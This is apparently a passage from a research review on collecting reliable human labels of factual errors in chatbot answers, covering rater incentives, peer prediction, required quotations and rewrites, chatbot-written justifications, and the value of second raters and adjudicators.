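There are also equilibria in which nobody checks anything. If every other rater labels at random, a careful rater earns no more than a careless one, so nobody has a reason to start checking. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that mixing in a few trusted, careful raters can break this equilibrium, because anyone might be paired with one. The payments still have to cover the effort of checking, so if only one partner in 20 is trustworthy and the rest label at random, a point has to be worth 20 times as much, or about $138 in the example.

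Raters can also agree by relying on a cue that takes little effort to check. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that a rater who makes no effort can only guess, but Gao and colleagues object that people can see a text's length, formatting or grammar at a glance. Suppose all raters flag every claim containing a large number, and this covers 20% of claims. They always agree, while chance agreement is 68%, so they earn 0.32 points per claim, more than three times what the careful raters earned. Adding a few trusted raters wouldn't stop this, because anyone who abandoned the rule would earn less when paired with any of the other raters. Gao and colleagues prove that every peer-prediction method that works without advance knowledge of how raters' judgments are related has this weakness in some settings.

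Fact-checkers could rely on how plausible a claim sounds, and those who did would miss the same plausible errors. Peer prediction would also pay raters well for copying the same chatbot, including its mistakes.

Gao and colleagues also prove that, for the methods they examined, combining peer prediction with random audits requires at least as many audits as using audits alone, because the audits have to overcome the rewards for following the crowd. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. The disagreement arises partly because Gao and colleagues try to minimise the number of audits and ignore the size of the rewards, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for cash.

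Field results for peer prediction are mixed. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people paid this way reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. They also report that grading with random audits worked well over three years in a large class. None of this involved professional fact-checkers, but for a buyer who can afford some expert checks, audits or seeded errors look safer than peer prediction.

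Three 2026 papers extend the theory. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* covers raters who give rankings or coarse grades, which could suit scales that run from "false" to "true". *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* proposes scoring a single worker by comparing repeated attempts at the same task with attempts at new ones. That would avoid paying for a second rater, but it may not expose a rater who misses the same error every time.

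Rewards for effort may put people with little time at a disadvantage, according to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025). A buyer who adds a bonus may therefore also need to lengthen a tight time limit.

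## Requiring a written justification

Seeded errors and audits test only a small share of a rater's labels. A buyer can also require a written justification with each label, such as the passage that settled it, and hope that raters can't produce one without doing the check. In one trial, workers who had to quote a passage judged 80% of web pages correctly, compared with 65% for workers who only gave a rating, and the experienced ones took about two seconds longer. But those workers were judging relevance to a search, and the evidence on factual errors is weaker. Raters can also now have a chatbot write the justification.

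### Four things a buyer can ask for

Besides a quotation, a source or a written reason, a buyer can ask for a corrected answer.

| Requirement | Work it forces | Labels it suits | Easiest shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quote the passage relied on | Opening a page and finding a sentence about the claim | Every label, except where the point is that no source mentions the claim | Quoting the first sentence on the right subject |
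| Cite a source | Finding a page on the subject | Every label | Pasting the top search result unread |
| Explain in free text | Putting a reason into words | Every label, or only reported errors | Writing something vague |
| Rewrite the answer | Finding the correct fact | Only reported errors | Deleting the doubtful claim |

Quotations are the easiest to check, because a program can search the page for the exact words. An explanation can show how a rater did a calculation or combined two sources, which a quotation can't. Rewriting a claim demands the most knowledge, because a rater who suspects a date is wrong has to find the right one to replace it.

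Studies often combine these forms of justification. Niwa and colleagues required a link and a passage, while Fan and Chang's students had to give a reason only for the problems they marked. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeFacto, a set of 2,561 machine-written summaries of news articles. For every summary, the rater decided whether the article supported all of it, explained the decision and picked a sentence from the article as evidence. A rater who reported an error also had to classify it, write instructions for correcting it and edit the summary.

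### Why "no error" becomes the quickest label

If a buyer requires a comment only for errors, a rater can save time by not reporting any. Suppose a comment takes 90 seconds to write and the rater could otherwise earn $16 an hour, so each comment costs the rater $0.40. In the earlier bonus example, a rater who earned $1 for catching an error and lost $0.25 for a false alarm would flag any claim with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Even if every claim counted towards that bonus, the cost of the comment would raise the threshold to 52%. A rater who thought a claim had a 40% chance of being wrong would then accept it.

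Raising the threshold for flagging an error reduces false alarms. Schmidtová and colleagues' workers, who seem to have flagged facts they couldn't quickly find, might have flagged fewer if they had had to explain each one. But for a team that mainly worries about missed errors, the requirement encourages the wrong label, because raters can avoid the writing by marking a claim as correct. Paying separately for each comment would compensate raters for the extra work, but it would also reward them for inventing errors.

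DeFacto's raters faced a milder version of this, because they had to explain their label either way, but reporting an error required additional work. Their pay varied with the difficulty of the assignment and apparently not with the label, so reporting an error probably meant more work for the same money. They still reported errors in 71% of the summaries.

### What quoting did for relevance judgments

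The clearest evidence that a quotation helps comes from *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016). Mechanical Turk workers judged how relevant 700 web pages were to 43 search topics, on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". In the control design, they only chose a rating. In the rationale design, they also pasted in two or three supporting sentences from the page. In a third design, another worker saw the first worker's rating and quotation and confirmed or changed the rating. Five workers judged each page under each design, for 10,500 judgments in all.

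The researchers compared the ratings with expert labels from TREC, a long-running programme for testing search engines. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) analyse the same trial more fully in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*.

| | Rating only | Rating and quotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One worker, relevant or not | 65% correct | 80% correct |
| One worker, three levels of relevance | 47% correct | 64% correct |
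| Five workers combined, relevant or not | 86% correct | 92% correct |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. The researchers ignored the quotations in this comparison, so the improvement came from asking workers for them rather than from using them. The improvement was largest for a single worker's label, which matters to a team that can afford only one rater per answer.

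Among workers who had completed at least 20 tasks, a judgment took 29 seconds on average with a quotation and 27 without. These workers were 8% of the total but made about half the judgments. Newcomers took longer to learn to work quickly when they had to quote. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that people have to find the relevant text to judge a page anyway, so copying it adds little time.

That explanation also shows why the two seconds may not carry over to fact-checking. Copying a sentence is quick for a rater who has already found it, but a rater who was going to judge a claim from memory would first have to search, which could take minutes. The requirement would then slow careless raters much more than careful ones, as the buyer wants, but average time would rise in proportion to how much checking raters had been skipping. Quoting can also be slow for careful raters if the buyer wants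 many passages. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Zaidan and colleagues in which trusted annotators took about twice as long to label a film review as positive or negative when they also highlighted the most important words and phrases supporting the label.

The 2016 trial paid workers $0.05 per page under both designs, which is a weakness because some may have expected the quotation to take longer and avoided the task or given up on it. Kutlu and colleagues checked whether the rationale design had simply attracted more experienced people, using the 43% of the data that remained after some records were lost. They found that it had not, and that accuracy was higher with a quotation among both experienced workers (78.5% against 63%) and newcomers (74.7% against 61.5%). But careless workers in either group could still have left the task that required a quotation. That would still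 help a buyer who recruits from an open marketplace, but a company with a fixed team of raters gains only if the same people do better work.

In an earlier study, Hosseini and colleagues (2012) asked workers for much less, only the first word of the sentence that settled a page's relevance, according to Kutlu and colleagues. With three judgments per page combined, accuracy was 82% in that design and 75% in a simpler one. The design with the one-word answer also had more test questions and advertised each topic to people who might know about it, so the difference in accuracy can't all be attributed to the one-word answer.

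### A larger study with lower accuracy

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, used the quotation requirement on a much larger scale, collecting 24,955 judgments of 4,991 pages. Majority votes of five workers matched the experts on 79.9% of pages, well below the 92% in the first trial, so requiring a quotation with every label doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Because every worker had to quote, the study doesn't show how much the requirement helped.

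Grouping the work by topic made majority votes more accurate. On a sample of 370 pages, the votes were right 78.1% of the time when workers finished one topic before starting the next and 67.3% when they switched between topics, though both groups had to quote. Workers who kept switching seem to have had trouble deciding how relevant a page had to be, and some rated pages too generously. A buyer checking factual answers could similarly give a rater a run of answers on one subject, which would also let the rater reuse sources.

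Some of the disagreement came from mistakes by the experts. Two of the researchers inspected 200 pages on which the majority and the expert differed, and agreed with the expert on only 51.5%. They attributed 21.5% to clear mistakes by the expert and most of the rest to differences of opinion. The workers' quotations made it easier to see why the workers and the expert had disagreed. Quotations in a gold-label set would similarly help its users find and correct bad labels.

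Filtering labels automatically by their quotations worked less well. The researchers discarded judgments whose quotations shared little text with other workers' quotations for the same page. This raised the accuracy of five combined judgments from 92% to 96% in the first trial but lowered it from 79.9% to 77.9% in the second.

### Proving that something is missing

A single passage can prove that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, because the useful part might be elsewhere. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for quotations only from workers who called a page relevant, but they feared this would push workers towards calling pages irrelevant, so they required a quotation for every label. For irrelevant pages, workers often quoted a sentence showing what the page was about, which was reasonable evidence. Others pasted an error message or placeholder Latin, or wrote "N/A".

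Fact-checkers also can't justify every label with a single passage. When they check one claim, a passage can support or contradict it, but can't show that no source supports it. When they check a whole answer, a passage can prove that it contains an error, but can't prove that it contains none.

A buyer who wants evidence for a "no error" rating on an answer with eleven claims needs up to eleven passages. Asking for one, as DeFacto did for each summary, gives evidence about one or two facts and lets the rater skim the rest. Labelling claim by claim, as Niwa and colleagues did, avoids this, but the rater must then record a passage for every claim, even though most claims are correct.

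### Explaining and arguing

Free-text explanations have a weaker record than quotations. Kutlu and colleagues summarise three studies. Alonso (2009) found that making comments compulsory led many workers to submit unhelpful text. Chang and colleagues (2017) found that asking for justifications did not by itself make image labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) had workers justify an answer and then reconsider it after reading an argument for the opposite one. This generally raised accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels raised it further.

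*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the prewritten argument with a live one, pairing workers who had given different answers and letting them argue in a chat window. The main task was to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The rules for this are harder than they sound. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official does not count as living in the city. Workers first had to pass a quiz on the rules and practise recognising good arguments.

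Across 23 hard questions, average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 workers who argued and by 6.8 points among 12 who only read an opposing argument and reconsidered. In a second task, a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, arguing raised 12 workers' accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. Both groups in the first task had written justifications, so the experiment mainly shows how much a reply from someone who disagrees can add to a written justification.

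Arguing took an average of 225 seconds per discussion, compared with 14 seconds for reconsidering alone, partly because workers had to wait for each other's replies. The workers who argued answered seven or eight questions each, with about one discussion per question, and each extra correct answer took about 22 minutes of discussion. Reconsidering alone took about two and a half minutes per extra correct answer but could not reach the same accuracy.

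The method also works only when raters disagree, so it won't catch a plausible but false date that both raters accept. It might help fact-checkers more when they interpret the evidence differently than when neither has looked for any.

### Rewriting answers to find factual errors

*Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of justification for factual errors in model answers. The study used 150 answers from the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, a collection in which earlier raters had highlighted hallucinations, meaning false or made-up content. Instead of highlighting errors, 40 people corrected the answers in a word processor that tracked their changes. Each person rewrote 15 answers, which took 61 minutes on average, or about four minutes per answer. Four people rewrote each answer, two using Google and two using GPT-4o with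 web search.

The researchers treated every deleted token as one the rewriter considered false. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that enough raters marked or deleted.

| Raters who had to agree | Highlighting | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 195 | 269 |
| Three-quarters | 87 | 226 |
| All | 30 | 157 |

Agreement was also higher for rewriting (0.756) than for highlighting (0.462). Agreement is the share of rater pairs who treated a token the same way, averaged over each answer and then over all answers. Liu and colleagues think rewriting kept people more focused because they had to see how the corrected answer would read.

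Other differences could explain part of the gap. The people who highlighted errors were a different group, and they could consult only Wikipedia. The study doesn't report how long they took, so the rewriters may also have spent longer. Up to six people highlighted each answer, and six people are less likely to all agree than four. If each rater independently marks a false word 80% of the time, all four will mark it 41% of the time and all six 26%. The agreement figure also isn't corrected for chance, so it can be high simply because people delete most of an answer.

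Deletions are also an imperfect count of errors. In one example, a model said the director David Sandberg's first film was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and added that it had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A rewriter substituted the correct film, *Lights Out*, and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so the deleted sentence was true of that film but no longer belonged in the answer. Every token in it still counted as a hallucination. Without a separate list of the true errors, nobody can say how much of the increase came from raters catching more of them.

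The experiment provides even less evidence about the temptation to report no errors. Mu-SHROOM contains answers selected because they appeared to include hallucinations, so participants nearly always had something to correct. In a set where most answers are right, a rater can finish at once by leaving an answer unchanged, and the buyer can't tell whether the rater checked it.

GPT-4o made no significant difference to how long people took or how much they deleted. People without a computer science background deleted about 25% more than those with one. The researchers suggest this was because many people in the first group had studied the humanities, which suited questions about history and art. If so, knowing the subject mattered more than the choice of search tool.

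### Errors that written explanations didn't prevent

DeFacto's raters had to explain every label, and they still missed many errors. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, rechecked 1,650 of its summaries. A language model suggested possible errors and the researchers decided which were real. Of the 500 summaries that DeFacto's raters had labelled consistent with the article, 128 contained errors. The researchers excluded another 88 because they couldn't settle whether a suggested error was real, which left 284 as consistent.

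The raters appear to have missed only a small share of the faulty summaries, because most of the summaries were faulty. If the same error rate holds for all 740 summaries that DeFacto labels consistent, about 190 of them have an error. The raters flagged 1,821 others, so if all those flags were right, they caught about 91% of the faulty summaries.

The written explanations were less complete as a record of individual errors. The second check raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131. The first figure already included some errors that the researchers had added and the explanations had left out, so the original explanations covered at most 76% of the total. One rater wrote that a summary of a darts final had information "not found in the source, e.g. BDO title, etc." but did not mention that it also gave a player a nationality the article never stated. One error was enough to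 justify the label, so the rater could stop after finding it.

The explanations varied in quality. From a sample of 400, Peisakhovsky and colleagues estimate that they could use 25% unchanged and had to split another 48% into separate errors. The other 27% were harder to fix because they were vague, incomplete, irrelevant or wrong.

Any detail in a summary that was not in the article counted as an error, even a correct first name, so many of the missed errors would not have misled a reader. The researchers had also told the model to suggest as many errors as possible, so the second check was thorough only at finding missed errors. No comparison group labelled these summaries without writing explanations, so the explanations may have helped, but they did not make the labels reliable enough to use as gold labels without a second check.

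### Deciding before or after explaining

In psychology, accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's views to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. The effect depends a lot on whether people have already made up their minds and whether they know what their audience thinks.

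When people expect to explain a view they haven't formed yet to someone whose opinion they don't know, they tend to look for weaknesses in their own thinking first. People who have already committed to a view put most of their effort into defending it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that defending a view this way makes people more extreme and rigid. People who know what the audience believes often just move towards it, and some move back once the audience has gone.

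A rater who marks a claim "correct" before writing the justification is then defending a decision. The easiest way to do that is to search for a page that agrees with the label, and such a page often exists when the claim is wrong but plausible. DeFacto had raters choose a label first, then explain it, then pick a sentence as evidence.

A better form would ask for the passage before the label, and raters would know this before they read the answer. Raters also shouldn't see the automatic judge's verdict or learn how many errors the buyer expects, since either would reveal what the audience thinks. These suggestions come from research on other kinds of judgment, and none of the rating studies above varied the order of the questions on the form. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts for the National Academies, called accountability "no panacea" and recommended controlled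 field trials, which would be much easier to run on raters than on analysts.

The workers in Cicero are a partial exception, because many changed their answers after arguing, even though they had committed to them beforehand. In the first task, workers made 79% of the changes because the other worker's argument convinced them and 18% because they had learned the rules better. Raters who write in a comment box get no reply, so they never have to deal with an objection.

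### Justifications written by a chatbot

All of these requirements depend on a justification being hard to fake. Kutlu and colleagues stated this assumption in 2020, when they expected that inventing a plausible quotation for a random label would take at least as much effort as doing the task. Language models have since made that assumption unsafe, because a rater can paste the question and answer into one, ask for a label with reasons, and get a fluent, specific paragraph within seconds.

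Some contractors evidently use AI to do their work. Cox (404 Media, September 2026) spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, two of whom said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happens "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts forbid the use of language models and it immediately removes anyone it catches. The article doesn't give a rate, and much of the work is judging the quality of responses, not checking facts.

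Reviewers on these projects look for very fast work, as well as repeated words and punctuation typical of AI, such as too many em dashes. Their instructions require them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and to keep their reasons secret so that contractors don't learn what to hide. Reviewers must not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or other AI tools, including Grammarly and machine translation.

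These signs depend on a comment's wording and how quickly it was submitted, so a contractor can avoid them all by rewording the text and waiting a few minutes before submitting. Careful raters can also show them, for instance if they write formally or know the subject well. Chen and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in Cicero's text boxes to discourage cheating, but a rater can retype a chatbot's answer from another screen.

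A justification is evidence of a check only if raters who did the check are more likely to produce it than raters who didn't. Suppose 70% of labels come from a real check, and a real check always leads to a good justification. If raters who skip the check produce a good justification 10% of the time, seeing one raises the chance that the rater checked from 70% to 96%. If a chatbot lets them produce one 95% of the time, the chance rises only to 71%.

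The 2016 and 2018 trials predate ChatGPT, so their workers could not use it to write their justifications. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from making careless work as slow as careful work. That part would now be smaller, but any gain from prompting honest raters to look more closely should remain.

Requiring an exact quotation with a link is still useful, because a passage that contradicts a claim is evidence against that claim no matter who or what found it. An adjudicator can open the page and read the passage without repeating the search. Chatbots can invent quotations, but a program can detect this by searching the linked page for the exact words. That check will miss a real quotation that omits a retraction in the next sentence.

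## Where more time stops helping, and what a second rater adds

In the search model, a rater's recall cannot exceed the ceiling C. With C at 0.8, as in the earlier examples, the rater misses at least one error in five however long the check lasts. A buyer who has already tried longer time budgets, bonuses and required quotations can catch more errors only by raising C or adding another rater. How much a second rater adds depends mainly on whether the two raters miss the same errors.

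### Why one rater hits a ceiling

A rater may never find an error for five main reasons: they don't know the subject, they have no source that settles the claim, they never think to doubt it, they are tired, or competent people disagree about it. The entries below on what pay and justifications could do are mostly inferences from the experiments already described.

| Cause | Could better pay help? | Could a required justification help? |
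| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing knowledge | Mainly by attracting people who know the subject | Little, because the rater may misread the passage |
| No available evidence | Only if it buys access to sources or a longer search | No, but it shows the buyer where evidence is missing |
| A claim the rater never doubts | Slightly | Yes, if every claim needs a passage |
| Fatigue | Perhaps for a while | No, because writing is extra work |
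| Disagreement among competent people | No | It explains the dispute but doesn't settle it |

GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, illustrates how a lack of expertise can limit what more time achieves. Rein and colleagues (2023) had skilled people from other fields answer the questions with full access to the web. They averaged more than half an hour per question and got about 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The researchers wanted questions that a web search couldn't easily answer, so most claims in chatbot answers should be easier to look up. Participants were also answering questions rather than checking someone else's answers, and checking can be easier when a wrong answer contains a visible mistake.

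Even people who know a field may not find the evidence in time. For *AirQA* (2025), three students with expertise in AI answered 98 questions about research papers. They had 20 minutes per question and could search the internet but not use a language model. They scored 56.6%. All three had trouble finding the right papers, and two also struggled with specialised terms. The study tested only one time limit, so it can't show whether an hour per question would have been enough.

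Raters should say when they can't settle a claim, so that the buyer can send it to someone else. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people almost stopped admitting they didn't know once AI advice was available. Paying for correct answers made them more accurate and less reliant on the advice, but they still admitted ignorance less often than people without AI. If raters can consult a chatbot, a lack of "can't tell" labels is therefore weak evidence that they could settle every claim.

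### Errors that people know enough to spot

People can also miss errors they know enough to correct. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer two, although many know that the ark was Noah's. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave people 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a swapped name or detail like this one. They warned participants in the instructions that some questions might be unanswerable, and included that as an answer option for every question.

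In an online experiment with 200 people, participants answered 54% of the altered questions as if nothing were wrong. The share was still 52% when Speckmann and Unkelbach counted only the questions for which a participant could supply the correct name or detail when asked directly, so lack of knowledge explained very few of these errors.

Money didn't help much either. In two later experiments, students gained or lost a fixed sum for each right or wrong answer. The table shows how many of the 20 altered questions they answered, on average, as if nothing were wrong.

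| Sum at stake per question | 315 students | Repeat with 298 students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| €0.15 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| €0.30 | 8.1 | 7.5 |

The trend was statistically significant in the first of these experiments but not in the repeat. Students could earn up to €12 on top of a €4 base payment, a large bonus for a short quiz. A bonus gives people a reason to investigate their doubts, but they have to notice something odd first. Speckmann and Unkelbach didn't test requiring a passage for every claim, but it should work better, because a rater who opens a page about the ark will see Noah's name.

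There is less evidence about fatigue. The search model assumes that a rater works as well in the last minute as in the first. If attention fades, recall will level off earlier than the curve predicts, and a fresh second rater may raise recall more than giving the first rater the same number of extra minutes.

### One 30-minute check or two 15-minute checks

Suppose a buyer can pay for 30 minutes of checking per answer. One rater could use all 30 minutes, or two raters could spend 15 minutes each without seeing each other's labels. With two raters, the team keeps every error that either finds. With the illustrative values used before (C = 0.8 and τ = 8 minutes), one rater finds 78% of the errors in 30 minutes and 68% in 15.

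If the two raters share the same ceiling, both miss the same 20% of errors. Each also has an e^(−15/τ) chance, about 15%, of missing any given findable error in the time allowed. Their combined recall is

C(1 − e^(−15/τ) × e^(−15/τ)) = C(1 − e^(−30/τ)) = 0.78

One rater finds the same share in 30 minutes. If the two raters' misses are fully independent, however, the chance that both miss an error is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10, so together they find about 90%. The gain of 12 percentage points comes entirely from the two missing different errors.

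Most real pairs will fall somewhere between these cases. Let φ (the Greek letter phi) be the correlation between two raters' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each rater has recall R, their combined recall is

1 − (1 − R)² − φR(1 − R)

At 15 minutes each, two raters find more than one 30-minute rater only if φ is below about 0.52.

This calculation overstates the benefit of a second rater, because both raters have to read the question and answer and learn something about the subject before finding any errors, while a single rater does this only once.

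| Start-up time per rater | One 30-minute check | Two 15-minute checks, same ceiling | Two 15-minute checks, independent misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 2 minutes | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 5 minutes | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 minutes | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

If start-up takes seven minutes, even fully independent raters have almost no advantage. Splitting the time between raters therefore suits short answers on familiar subjects better than long technical ones.

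A second rater adds less when both raters check claims in the same order. With the eleven claims in the earlier example, each would check the first five in 15 minutes, and neither would reach the last six. If they also miss the same errors among the claims they check, their combined recall is 0.36, compared with 0.73 for one rater working for 30 minutes. The buyer can avoid this overlap by having one rater start from the end.

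### How much raters' misses overlap

Raters seem to make many of the same mistakes. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, individual raters correctly judged 75.1% of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The majority vote, from an average of 5.5 raters per sentence, was correct for 80.6%. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, a majority of five raters would have been right about 90% of the time.

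Practice may have helped more than voting. In a later round, individual raters from the same pool averaged 82.7% on the same sentences, higher than the earlier majority vote, though some of that improvement could come from changes in who took part. A buyer with a fixed budget might do better to keep the same raters for longer than to hire five new ones for every sentence.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured φ directly, but between people and models rather than between two people. Across 3,957 items, from factual questions to judgments about whether an AI agent's plan was safe, the correlation between the mistakes of a three-person vote and those of a model was 0.41. Between two models, Sonnet and Gemini, it was 0.60. In the 15-minute example, a φ of 0.41 would give a combined recall of 81%, slightly better than one long check,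 and 0.60 would give 76%, slightly worse. The tasks varied too much for these figures to be more than a rough guide, but they suggest that a person and a model make a better pair than two models.

That advantage shrinks if the person sees a model's suggestions first. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the human votes were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when people chose from a list of Sonnet's suggested answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with a different kind of help from Gemini. The researchers can't confirm that they assigned people to these conditions at random, so other differences may have contributed. They also found that much longer working times didn't consistently bring higher accuracy.

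Translation offers a closer comparison between giving one person more time and bringing in someone else. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in machine-translated news. They then reviewed and edited a finished set of marks, either their own or a colleague's, without being told whose it was. The percentages below are relative to the number of earlier marks.

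| | Chinese to English, own marks | Chinese to English, colleague's marks | English to German, own marks | English to German, colleague's marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New errors added | 30% | 59% | 41% | 55% |
| Earlier marks deleted | 11% | 25% | 10% | 21% |

Translators found many new errors when they rechecked their own texts, so their first pass had apparently fallen well short of what they could find. Colleagues who did the second check added more marks than the original translators did, but also deleted about twice as many. For Chinese to English, the net number of marks rose 34% with a colleague and 19% with the same person. For English to German, the increases were closer, at 34% and 31%.

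These translations have no complete list of true errors, so some of the additions may be false alarms. But separate groups of translators agreed more with each other after the second pass, which suggests that at least some of the additions were real errors.

A second rater who sees the first rater's labels saves time but may adopt some of the same mistakes, a risk that independent checking avoids. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in one document per language pair, and reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. One reviewer kept 79%.

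### What to do when only one rater sees an error

Keeping every flag from two raters also keeps both raters' false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, independently of the other, together they wrongly flag almost 10%. A team could instead keep only the claims that both raters flag independently, but this discards every error that only one of them found. The team could also show each unmatched flag to the other rater and keep it if that rater agrees.

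The table compares these rules for two raters who each work for 15 minutes, miss errors independently, and need no start-up time. It assumes that a rater shown the other's flag confirms 80% of real errors and 20% of false alarms, and it leaves out the time spent confirming.

| Rule | Share of errors kept | Correct claims labelled wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 30-minute rater | 78% | 5% |
| Keep any flag from two raters | 90% | 10% |
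| Keep a flag if the other rater also made or confirms it | 81% | 2% |
| Keep only claims that both flag independently | 46% | 0.3% |

Confirmation loses much less recall than requiring two independent discoveries, because recognising an error that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

*JuICE* (2026) describes a larger version of this design, used to find cultural and linguistic errors. One example is a story in which the scent of jasmine is a sign of peace, though many Indonesians associate it with spirits and funerals. In the first stage, two native speakers and two language models separately marked errors in each of 1,050 model responses. In the second, each speaker reviewed the other's marks, and both reviewed the models' marks. A mark stayed in the final set only if every human reviewer agreed with it.

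The share of the first speaker's marks that the second speaker confirmed ranged from 64% for American responses in English to 87% for Bangladeshi responses in Bengali. The rest were discarded, though some were probably real errors. The rule is also stricter for errors that only a model found, because two people have to accept them. If each reviewer recognises 80% of real errors and reviewers decide independently, an error found by a person has an 80% chance of being kept, while one found only by a model has a 64% chance.

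*JuICE* calls its final labels conservative and acknowledges that they may miss subtle or debatable errors. Favoring precision over recall in this way affects the scores of automatic judges. More than half of the marks made by the two best-scoring judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, matched no labeled error. Most of these may be false alarms, but a judge would also lose points for marking a real error that one reviewer had rejected.

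### Adjudicating medical answers

A team can also bring in a separate adjudicator to settle doubtful labels. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, did this with 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They had prompted the chatbot to insert an error in 140 of the responses. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers first labelled each response section by section, usually a paragraph or list item at a time.

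Pairs of first-pass raters gave a section the same label 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15. Alpha corrects agreement for chance, as kappa does, but it also works when the number of raters varies from item to item. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters mostly agreed that sections had no error. They unanimously flagged only six of the 1,741 sections with at least two raters.

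Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudication. First-pass raters had disagreed about 402 of them, and GPT-5 alone had flagged another 389. In 35, everyone seemed to have missed an inserted error, and the remaining eight had been flagged by raters but not by GPT-5. Medical experts and fact-checkers (online workers who had passed a fact-checking test) adjudicated all the sections separately, and the fact-checkers also had to find evidence.

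| Comparison within the 834 sections | Medical adjudicators | Fact-checkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-pass rater saw no error, adjudicator did | 70% | 64% |
| First-pass rater saw an error, adjudicator didn't | 3% | 5% |

Cecil and Freedman chose the sections because something already suggested an error. This left out most of the sections that everyone had correctly accepted, so these are not overall miss rates.

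The researchers estimated recall by combining the adjudicated labels with the labels for sections on which nobody had disagreed. Measured against this combined set, the average first-pass rater found 21% of the erroneous sections when medical experts adjudicated and 20% when fact-checkers did. The set would usually omit any error that all the first-pass raters and GPT-5 missed, so true recall could be lower.

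Some of the gap, however, comes from differences in the task. The first-pass instructions said that raters need not verify references, while medical adjudicators could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Adjudicators also read comments from the first-pass raters and GPT-5 before making their final decision. Medical adjudicators reported errors in 65% of their judgments before reading the comments and in about 85% afterwards. The comments may have alerted them to real errors or led some to report false ones. Even before reading the comments, though, they questioned many sections that first-pass raters had passed.

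In the first pass, medical professionals found only 12% of the sections that the medical adjudicators labeled erroneous, while students found 22% and AI researchers 37%. The researchers and students had to find at least one source for each response, but the professionals could rely on what they knew. The groups checked different sections, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the results fit the idea that knowledgeable people may not look up claims that sound right.

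Overall verdicts were unreliable too. When a response had one or two sections and all of them were erroneous, first-pass raters' most common verdict was that the whole response was fully accurate, even though under the search model a rater would often be able to tell that an answer contained errors without finding them all.

When GPT-5 was tested as an automatic judge, only 2% of its flags counted as correct if the reference was limited to sections on which first-pass raters agreed, because those raters had agreed on so few errors. Against either set of adjudicated labels, 90% of its flags counted as correct.

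The 90% is somewhat high, because adjudicators had reviewed the flags from that run of GPT-5 but would not have seen new flags from another judge. Cecil and Freedman therefore ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine more times each. Against the medical adjudicators' labels, about 82% of the new GPT-5 flags and 83% of Gemini's were correct. Recall was 67% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini, compared with 71% in the original GPT-5 run. If a team compares several judges without letting each nominate sections for adjudication, the set will favour the judge that helped build it.

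Adjudicators often disagreed with each other as well. Where two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05. Alpha is low partly because the experts called nearly all of these sections erroneous, and with only 114 sections the estimate is imprecise. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. One adjudicator's decision therefore doesn't settle whether a section contains an error. More time may not settle it either. The first-pass guidelines use the example claim that flu viruses survive on surfaces for up to 48 hours. Some reliable sources give 24 hours and others give longer, so another half hour of searching might only turn up more sources that disagree.

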